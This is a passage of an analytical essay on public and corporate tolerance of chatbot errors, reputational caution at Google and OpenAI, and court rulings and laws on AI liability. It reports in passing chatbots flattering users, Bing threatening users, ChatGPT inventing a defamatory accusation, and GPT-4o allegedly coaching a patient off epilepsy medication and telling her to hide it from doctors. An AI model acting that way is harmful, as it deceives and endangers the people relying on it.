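Language models have become much more reliable at recalling facts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests them on difficult questions from several professional fields. Its main index is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Artificial Analysis made the test harder in between, which should have made the gain look smaller.

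Even Claude Fable 5.1, which answers 68% of the questions correctly, has an index of only 46, so it must answer about 22% wrongly and decline only about 10%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was more extreme. In the spring of 2026 it had the highest accuracy, 57% by Artificial Analysis' count, and arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) gives its hallucination rate as 86%. These figures imply that it got about 37% of the questions wrong and declined about 6%.

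Kalai and colleagues, who blame models' guessing on the way tests are graded, compare two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA. The last two rows below show scores calculated from their figures in two different ways.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Score if only right answers count | 22 | 24 |
| Score if each wrong answer costs a point | −4 | −51 |

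On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini wins by two points despite making nearly three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that a few specialized hallucination tests can help much unless the scoring of the main tests also changes.

The rapid gains on AA-Omniscience, which does penalise wrong answers, suggest that developers can reduce guessing when a prominent test measures it. But users may also reward guessing, as the email experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues suggested, and a chatbot that often declines may lose customers to one that always answers. In the broadcasters' study, the assistants declined 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The questions differed, so this is only a hint of a trend.

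### Trust and use

A survey that asked the same people over several years whether they trusted chatbots and whether they used them could show whether tolerance was rising. The closest thing is the Reuters Institute's annual survey, which covers many of the same countries each year but does not track individuals. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Only 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots. The share was 44% among users and 17% among everyone else.

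So more than half of the people who got news from a chatbot did not say they trusted it. That looks like tolerance, though some may have been undecided and others may check what they read. Among people who clicked through to a source, chatbot users were more likely than search users to be verifying something. But most people probably don't click. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they follow the links.

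The Reuters Institute's results can't show whether people became more tolerant of errors or came to think that the products had improved, because they include a trend for use but a figure for trust in 2026 only. A rise in use with flat trust would suggest more tolerance, while a rise in both would suggest that people thought the products were better. It is also unclear how far trust leads people to use chatbots and how far using them builds trust.

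Combining different surveys doesn't help, as the British figures show. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of people in the UK used chatbots for news and 6% trusted AI answers, according to Press Gazette. Yet the regulator Ofcom found that one in five used AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). In BBC research from 2025, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Opinion can hardly vary that much within one country in about a year, so the wording of the questions must explain much of the difference.

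Growth in use can also cancel out an improvement in quality. In the BBC's tests, the share of flawed answers fell from 51% to 37%, a drop of 27%. The rise in users from 7% to 10% is a 43% increase. If each user asks as many questions as before, the total number of flawed answers rises by about 4%. The two figures cover different places and periods, so this only illustrates how a society can put up with as many errors as before while each user gets a better product.

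### The missing comparison with people

People make mistakes too, but few studies measure how many they would make at the same task. Agnoli and colleagues did not grade doctors on the HealthBench questions, and the broadcasters did not grade journalists. A doctor answering 3,611 long questions in writing would surely lose some points for incomplete answers. Without a doctors' score to compare, it is hard to know how bad 21.6% is.

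*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) comes closer to a comparison. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its own capabilities index, on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees. That standard isn't a human error rate, because employees presumably also fall short of it at times.

Overviews can also be compared with the page of links they have partly replaced. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.73, while all the links on the first page of results averaged 0.61. But the top link alone scored higher than the overviews' sources. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews' sources scored lower than the top five links on four of six criteria. Overviews may therefore have led to less credible sources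 for readers who used to open only the first result, and more credible ones for readers who went further down the page.

These comparisons are more relevant to whether people are right to tolerate the errors than to whether tolerance has changed, because human accuracy has probably not changed much since 2022.

### What can be said for each use

People took to ChatGPT for casual chat within days of its launch, when it still made the same kinds of mistakes as its predecessors, so later improvements can't explain why they accepted it. The launch may have revealed a tolerance people already had, since nobody had measured beforehand how much error they would accept from a general chatbot. The models have improved so much since then that the growth in use could have happened without people becoming any more tolerant.

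Google very likely became willing to release search features with a higher error rate in early 2023, when it launched Bard over its reviewers' objections. Its AI Overviews have since become more accurate, which may be enough to explain why Google has kept them. How many errors searchers will tolerate is unknown, because they see the overviews without having chosen to use them.

AI answers about news have improved, but most people still don't trust them. The growing minority who use them anyway are either more tolerant of errors than other people or better at checking the answers, and no survey has distinguished between these explanations.

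Better accuracy is least convincing as an explanation in medicine. Google's overviews have no earlier HealthBench results, so nobody can say whether they have improved. But in 2022 Google let invited testers talk to LaMDA about dogs, and its overviews now answer nearly every long health question while missing almost half the points for accuracy. Google evidently accepts a much higher error rate in medical answers than it did then. This doesn't show that patients have become more tolerant, because a parent who doesn't know that an answer leaves out a warning sign hasn't accepted the omission.

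## Whether reputational caution worked as a safety brake

Google would hardly have let a language model answer questions about head injuries before ChatGPT's success weakened the company's fear of embarrassment. That doesn't show that the fear protected the public, because fear can delay a product without making it safer, and a chatbot released three years late may do the same damage. It is much easier to determine whether the fear delayed chatbots than whether it prevented any harm.

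### How long the delay lasted

In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford University, Google co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) said the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Brin had given up his executive post in 2019, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him, but he had no obvious reason to invent it. As a second explanation, he said that after Google's researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, the company did not take it very seriously or spend enough on computing power to scale it up.

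Google described LaMDA's predecessor, Meena, in January 2020 and began opening Bard to the public 38 months later, in March 2023. If Brin is right that Google underinvested, caution explains only part of that gap.

The public's wait did not depend on Google alone. If each company i would release a chatbot at time Tᵢ, the first one reaches the public at

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Google's refusals to release its chatbots could keep the technology from the public only until someone less cautious had built a good one. When several reviewers inside a company have a veto, the strictest one decides whether a product launches, but across the industry the boldest company decides when the public gets it. ChatGPT came out 34 months after Google described Meena and almost four months after Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to Americans.

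After ChatGPT succeeded, Google shortened its reviews, and it has since moved from testing by invitation to much bolder releases. In November 2025 it put Gemini 3 into products with billions of users on the day the model launched, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). Altman responded by postponing other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Gemini 3 was a far better model than LaMDA, so its quick release is weak evidence about how much error Google would accept.

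### The argument of *Decoding Intentions*

The best-known argument that ChatGPT's launch made the industry less safe comes from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET paper by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner. The paper is mainly about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. These signals can rely on a public commitment that limits the sender's later choices, money already spent, payments due later, or an outlay the sender can recover over time.

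One of their case studies compares OpenAI with its rival Anthropic. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a detailed account of the model's risks. Researchers liked the document, but Imbrie and colleagues thought it had largely failed to signal a commitment to safety, because ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had responded to ChatGPT by trying to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. Imbrie and colleagues thought this looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

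They described damage that came from rivals' reactions, and did not argue that ChatGPT's model, GPT-3.5, was especially dangerous. Other OpenAI customers were already using GPT-3.5 on a large scale, and the writers presumed this was why OpenAI had not published similar safety tests for ChatGPT.

This also limits what reputational caution could have achieved before November 2022. Any harm GPT-3.5 could do, it could already do through those customers' products, and Google's restraint with LaMDA did not prevent that. The restraint was worth more if the danger was hasty competition, because while it lasted Google's reviewers had time to object.

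Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Imbrie and colleagues counted the delay as a costly signal because Anthropic gave up revenue it might never recover. They thought it showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have caused.

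Fear of embarrassment cannot explain much of Anthropic's delay, since hardly anyone outside the field had heard of the company. The example suggests that a developer can hold a model back out of concern for how its release might affect the race. But Anthropic published its explanation only when it was starting to sell Claude, and a young company with no finished product may have had other reasons to wait. The policy also relied on another developer going first, and although it delayed Claude by about a year, it could not have delayed ChatGPT.

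Some critics doubted even that. In a discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023, one commenter suspected that Claude was ahead of the best public systems when it was released, and feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding each other up. A later critique, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, argues that the restraint did not last. Anthropic's models have since led several rankings, so the company no longer waits for rivals to catch up.

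Toner was on OpenAI's board when *Decoding Intentions* appeared in October 2023. Futurism reports that Altman reprimanded her in an email that The New York Times saw, saying the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. Toner later said Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. The board dismissed Altman that November, and he returned within five days.

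The paper's part in the dismissal is disputed. Gwern Branwen, quoted in Willison (2023), thought Altman had used an "inoffensive page" as a pretext for winning a majority on the board. Toner said the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Whatever Altman's motive, his reported email shows that OpenAI now had a reputation to protect too. In this case, concern for that reputation led him to rebuke a critic and did not make any product safer.

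### Harm that embarrasses nobody

Timnit Gebru said Google was slow because it had no business reason to risk its reputation. This implies that its caution would last only until such a reason appeared, and events fit her view. Google's managers may instead have cared about harm all along and decided in 2023 that their chatbot had become safe enough, though two of the company's own reviewers disagreed about Bard and were overruled.

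Even sincere fear of embarrassment protects people unevenly. A company that cares only about its reputation will compare possible failures by

expected loss = (chance of a scandal) × (damage to the company if there is one)

The harm to the user does not appear in that product. Two invented cases show how much this can matter:

| | Offensive joke | Unhealthy attachment to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
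| Harm to the user | $10 | $50,000 |
| Chance of a scandal | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Damage to the company from a scandal | $1 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss to the company | $1,000 | $500 |

The company has twice as much reason to prevent the joke, although the attachment does 5,000 times as much harm. Reputational caution works best when harm is quick, public and easy to trace to the product's maker, as it was when Tay abused people on Twitter. A user's attachment to a chatbot can grow over months of private conversation in which no single message would look shocking in a screenshot, and afterwards it may be hard to tell what part the chatbot played in the harm.

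### What followed at Character.AI

Google's caution also led people to leave. Fox Business reports that Sundar Pichai personally asked Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer to stay and keep working on LaMDA but would not promise to release it. They left and incorporated Character Technologies in November 2021. Shazeer later said, "We'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup."

Google had refused to let the public talk to LaMDA. Within about a year of leaving the company, two of LaMDA's makers released a public chatbot product, Character.AI, in 2022. Users could create characters and talk to them, including historical figures such as Socrates and stock types such as psychologists.

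In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Other parents also sued. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reports three complaints in two days in September 2025, one of which accused the developers of rating the product as safe for children. The parents claimed that chatbot companions had encouraged emotional dependence, self-harm or violent thoughts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*.

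The parents also named Google in their lawsuits, after the two founders returned to the company in 2024 under a deal worth about $2.7 billion. Google had avoided the embarrassment of releasing LaMDA, but it later faced much graver accusations over a chatbot that its former employees had built elsewhere.

Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement. The companies did not disclose the terms, and OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports that they did not admit wrongdoing. The lawsuits show a kind of harm that a test for rude replies would miss, but there are too few of them to establish how common it is, and no court decided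 whether the chatbots had caused it.

Public pressure eventually had an effect. Character.AI said it barred minors from its platform in October 2025, about three years after launch and a year after Garcia sued. The bad publicity and lawsuits came at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

Google's strictness may even have made things worse, if a limited release of LaMDA would have kept its creators, Shazeer and De Freitas, at a company with more reviewers. This is speculation, since they might have left anyway, as the Google researchers who founded Cohere and Adept did, and another start-up could have thought of chatbot companions. But any estimate of the harm Google's caution prevented should subtract the harm it shifted to other companies.

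### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI had a different theory of safety, which it calls iterative deployment. A developer releases a system while its abilities are limited and its mistakes are survivable, watches how people use it, corrects problems, and only then releases something more capable. Meanwhile, schools, lawmakers and users get used to the technology. On this view, Google's secrecy was a risk, because a company that develops its systems in private must eventually release a powerful one to people with no experience of anything like it. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a step in this process.

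Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, made the argument on democratic grounds. "Safety is not a state; it's a conversation, a negotiation," Achiam (2023) wrote. He argued that everyone the technology affects has a stake in deciding which risks are acceptable, but that people can take part only if they know there is something to decide. He credited Altman with bringing the public into the discussion. Achiam was defending his own chief executive in the week Altman returned to his job, but his argument holds without the praise, since nobody outside Google could judge whether LaMDA was safe.

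OpenAI still holds this view. In a 2026 statement of principles, Altman wrote, "We will learn quickly and course-correct," which TechRadar used as the title of an article.

There is evidence that releasing AI products publicly helps companies and users learn about their faults. Meta used conversations with BlenderBot 3 to train a better successor. Ten days of public use were enough for Microsoft to find a limit on conversation length that made Bing's chatbot behave better, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update after three days. Public use also taught people about hallucination in a way laboratory tests could not have done: it surprised them when Galactica appeared but was common knowledge a year later.

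In all of these cases, users could see the fault and had some reason to report it. Other faults feel pleasant at the time, so learning from users can make a product more harmful. Shazeer told The Washington Post, in an article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that engagement on Character.AI rose by more than 30% the first time he applied user feedback. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night counts as a success by that measure. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, and named thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely reason the model became too flattering.

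Speed matters as well. The number of people a fault harms before its maker corrects it is roughly

N × r × T

where N is the number of users, r is the share of them it harms each month, and T is the number of months until repair. For equal N and r, a fault that lasts three years harms about 110 times as many people as one that lasts ten days. N also grew much faster than anyone at OpenAI had planned. When ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, Altman himself warned that such rapid adoption could outpace society's safeguards, according to a summary in AllMind's *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is worried*.

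Altman has been more relaxed about people's attachment to chatbots. PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'* reports his view, from December 2025, that society would work out over time how to deal with unhealthy relationships with them. That may be true, but it doesn't help people who are harmed in the meantime.

Like the caution it replaced, iterative deployment thus does little about faults that cause no outcry. Fear of embarrassment stops a company from releasing a product with faults that would cause an outcry, while early release lets the company correct such faults after the outcry.

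### Altman's promise to accept less risk

If more capable systems can do more damage, a developer that releases them in stages should become stricter at each stage. Altman promised to do this in January 2023, when he criticised Google's plan to "recalibrate" its risk. *NYT: Google will “recalibrate” the risk of releasing AI*, a forum post, quotes his tweet and a warning from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory. Hassabis had just urged competitors to be more careful and compared some of them to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

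OpenAI's record since then is mixed. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on controlling very capable AI, resigned and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman replied that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

In April 2025 OpenAI said it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It added that its safeguards would stay at a more protective level. The policy still allowed OpenAI to accept more risk because of a competitor, which Altman had criticised Google for doing. OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk that it had to assess before a release, as Goldman and Kahn (2025)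 report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Manipulation is especially hard to notice because it works best on people who are unaware of it. However, OpenAI slowed its Astra model in 2026 over the model's hacking abilities, as Altman's promise would require.

Toner and Tasha McCauley concluded from their time on OpenAI's board that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives," as they wrote in The Economist (quoted by Hetzner). They had lost a fight with Altman, but Google's treatment of its reviewers in 2023 supports their conclusion.

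### If ChatGPT had not launched

Several companies were close to releasing something similar in November 2022. The dates in the last column are estimates:

| Company | How close it was | Probable launch without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4 | Spring 2023 |
| Microsoft | Had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India | First half of 2023 |
| Google | Had planned to release LaMDA by the end of 2022, according to Blake Lemoine | During 2023, probably in a limited form |
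| Anthropic | Had a working model from spring 2022 | Some time after a rival's launch |
| Start-ups | Character.AI was already public; the search company Neeva was developing a chat interface | 2022 or 2023, to a smaller audience |

In 2025 Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have released its own chatbot a few months later, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He may be right, but Google had turned down such launches for years, and as chief executive of a company that was late, he has reason to say it was nearly ready.

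Pichai said the chatbot, LaMDA, still had many problems and had not reached a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". That standard depends on public acceptance, and people may accept a product that harms them. He added that he was excited when ChatGPT launched because he "knew the window had shifted". LaMDA was no more accurate that week than the week before, so the shift must have been in what the public would accept or in how much it wanted a chatbot.

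If ChatGPT had not launched when it did, OpenAI or Microsoft would probably have released the first widely used chatbot within about six months, with a stronger model. But the public could have responded very differently. If that first chatbot had been Bing's, which threatened users and declared its love for a journalist, Microsoft's managers would not have had ChatGPT's popularity to reassure them. They might have withdrawn the chatbot as they had withdrawn Tay, and other companies might have become more cautious for another two years.

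How much ChatGPT hastened the change therefore depends mostly on the chance of a bad first reception. If that chance was 30%, and a failure would have added 24 months to a six-month wait, the expected delay is

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 30 ≈ 13 months

The 30% is a guess. At 10% the answer is about eight months, and at 50% it is 18 months. On any of these figures, the fear of embarrassment that remained in 2022 would probably have delayed popular chatbots by months or a couple of years, and the race that worried Imbrie and colleagues would still have started.

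### Evidence that would decide each question

Google's launch reviews could settle most of the argument about timing. If Google held back LaMDA because of a measured fault that Bard no longer had, the delay was an ordinary decision about quality. If Google released Bard with the same fault, it had held back LaMDA either because it feared embarrassment or because it had no business reason to launch. Brin's remark and the objections of Bard's reviewers suggest the second explanation, but Google has not published the error rates needed to compare the two systems.

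Harm is harder to assess because a delay also postpones benefits. Suppose a product would do each user $2 of harm and $5 of good a month. Delaying it for a year would spare each user $24 of harm but deny them $60 of benefits. Such a delay helps people only if the developer uses the time to make the product safer, society uses it to prepare, or the harm falls on people who get none of the benefit. Google found and filtered some of LaMDA's faults between 2021 and 2023, but nobody has shown how much harm that prevented.

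Google or Microsoft could have used the waiting lists for Bard and Bing to study the chatbots' effects on users. They could have admitted people in random order, then asked both those admitted and those still waiting about their health decisions, their mood and how much time they spent with other people. This would have detected harms that newspapers didn't report, including any that users did not blame on the chatbot. To detect an attachment that takes months to form, the companies would have had to keep some people waiting for most of a year, but Microsoft dropped its waiting list after three months.

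## How courts and laws now price errors

A person whom a chatbot has harmed can sue its maker even if no newspaper takes an interest. Errors can therefore cost a company money when the public shrugs at them. In the launch rule, e* = (G + W) / (Nk), the cost of each error then has two parts:

k = r + L

Here r is the damage to the company's reputation, and L is the average legal cost per error, including the many errors nobody sues over. If the public stopped caring about mistakes, r would fall to zero, and without L the company would accept any error rate. If one error in a million leads to a $1 million judgment, L is $1. A company that expects to gain $10 million from 100 million answers would then accept an error rate of at most 10%.

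Companies can also be liable for harm that embarrasses nobody. In the earlier comparison, a company expected to lose $1,000 from an offensive joke but only $500 from a user's unhealthy attachment, even though the attachment did $50,000 of harm. If one such user in 100 won full compensation, the attachment would cost the company another $500 on average, giving it as much reason to prevent the attachment as the joke. Courts have only begun to settle how large L is, and they have disagreed about how much a warning reduces it.

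### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes", described the firm as known for dubious practices, and accused it of luring customers into subscriptions and changing its name to avoid detection. Google's system had confused the publisher with other companies. It cited a law firm's warning about one of them, but the warning didn't mention the publisher.

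The publisher and a subsidiary complained by email through lawyers on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at that address, so they used its online form. A search eight days later still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and was liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. Germany's highest civil court had given ordinary search results that protection, because the internet is hard to use without search engines and their operators cannot vet every page. In its judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026), the regional court refused to extend the protection to AI Overviews. Google's system had written new text, with its own structure and with claims that none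 of the linked pages contained. Google controlled the algorithm and could compare an overview with its sources, as Xu and colleagues did automatically in their audit. People could also use the internet well without overviews. If Google were not liable, the publisher might have nobody to sue, since the cited websites had never made the claims.

Google's lawyers also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges accepted that users can check, but held that this does not excuse a false statement. They compared an overview to a newspaper's front page, which has to be right even for people who never open the paper. They added that the feature would be far less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable. This is a good point against Google, which offers overviews so that people don't have to read the sources.

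The court granted an interim injunction against eight kinds of statement about the publisher, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach or up to six months' detention for managers. It rejected two of the publisher's requests and ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs. The publisher had not asked for damages, and German law allows such an injunction without proof of fault. The first error therefore cost Google little beyond legal fees, but repeating it could be expensive. Google objected that the text had already disappeared, but the court said the algorithm might produce it again.

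Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and the theory of liability unusual. The theory's reach is still uncertain. The judges considered whether Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint, but did not need to decide because the publisher had complained twice. If other courts adopt that limit, companies will not be liable for errors that nobody reports. Google said in June that it would appeal, and a spokesperson said the case was about "specific and narrowly defined errors", according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

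### An airline's chatbot and a radio host

Air Canada had tried a similar defence two years earlier. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page with the actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew at full price, and the airline refused a refund.

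In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a written disclaimer would have worked. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. If one misinformed customer in 100 won the same amount, L would be about C$8 per error. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, now rules out the airline's main argument in that state by barring defendants from pleading that an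 AI system caused the harm autonomously.

OpenAI did much better in Georgia in May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts how the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit from a link. ChatGPT first said it could not open links. When he kept trying, it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Riehl found within an hour and a half that this was false, but Walters sued for defamation.

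The judge ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it was at fault under the higher standard for public figures. He also admitted that he had suffered no damage.

Walters had also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make false statements. This argument directly challenged the error rate at which a company may release a product, and it failed. The judge reasoned that accepting it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", according to the order quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

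| Case | What users could have seen | What the court made of it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | A link to the correct policy | Customers need not double-check | C$812.02 for the customer |
| Walters | Repeated warnings about errors | This reader had no reason to believe the output, and the warnings were evidence of care | OpenAI won |
| Munich | Links to sources | The chance to check does not excuse a false statement | Injunction against Google |

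Differences in the readers and the legal claims help explain the different results. The Georgia judge asked how one well-informed journalist would have read the answer, while the Munich judges considered hurried readers and found no hint in the overview that it might be unreliable. Moffatt was a customer who lost money by relying on the answer he was given. Walters had to prove fault, but the publisher did not. A disclaimer seems to protect a company best when the reader has noticed and believed it, and that reader is also the least likely to be harmed.

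### How a falling standard lowers the price

Negligence law compares a company with what a careful company in the same business would do. If s is the highest error rate consistent with reasonable care, and h is the average harm per error, then in a simple version

L = 0 if e ≤ s, and L = h if e > s

A company that meets the standard pays nothing for its remaining errors. Under strict liability, it would pay h for each error that caused harm, however careful it had been. If its product were worth more than the harm it does, the company could pay and keep operating, as manufacturers do, although the judge in Georgia feared that strict liability would make it impossible to run a language model.

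The court relied on unrebutted testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors, but Goldman, a law professor, points out that a company of its size more or less sets the industry's standard, which smaller ones may struggle to meet. If every company releases less accurate products because a rival did, s rises and the law may excuse the resulting errors. Public tolerance can have the same effect, since the court counted Riehl's familiarity with hallucination in OpenAI's favour. AEI (2025) is more optimistic and argues that the ruling rewards companies both for warning users and for working to reduce falsehoods.

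Goldman also thought the case was too weak to settle much. A plaintiff with real losses might do better. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an overview that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Unlike Walters, Wolf River says it lost customers.

### The suits over deaths

The suits against OpenAI in San Francisco involve far larger sums. On 3 February 2026 a judge ordered that a group of them be coordinated, and the National Law Review counted twelve. They include one by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing.

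In November 2025, OpenAI argued in response to the Raines that their son's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. Its filing also cited terms of use that forbade using the product for self-harm and required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. The disclaimer is therefore at issue again, but this time its reader was much less able than Riehl to protect himself. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the families were still waiting on 1 December 2026 to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

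If a chatbot counts as a product, the families may be able to use strict liability for defective design. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that American courts have typically treated software as a service, and predicts that the negligence claims will depend on causation. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to go ahead in 2025, but the case settled before a jury could consider them. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 another federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

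A newer suit concerns something closer to an ordinary wrong answer. Bowen Wan's parents allege that, before she died, GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026).

States have taken a different approach. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of deceptively promising safety and reliability that its products lacked. The complaints cite dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice as well as violence, suicide and the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa has added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. If the states win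 on deception, a company could reduce L by making fewer errors or, much more cheaply, by promising less.

### European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

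Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to the preamble, a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The company cannot exclude its liability by contract either, so terms of use like those OpenAI cited against the Raines would give a company much less protection.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so neither the Munich publisher nor Moffatt could have used it. The preamble also excludes information as such, which may rule out some claims over wrong answers. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish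 on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Courts will have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to chatbots. A chatbot's maker could argue that bad medical advice is also just information, and a claimant would reply that the software generating it is defective.

The EU's AI Act mainly imposes duties on companies before and after they release a product. Companies that supply general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and the makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Systems for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will need an appropriate level of accuracy, which the supplier must declare. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.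 The Act sets no maximum error rate, and an ordinary chatbot is not usually high-risk. The judges in Munich found that the Act offered the publisher only the chance to complain to a regulator.

### Laws about catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The biggest must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the biggest face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a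 model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| Law | Main date | Ordinary errors | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
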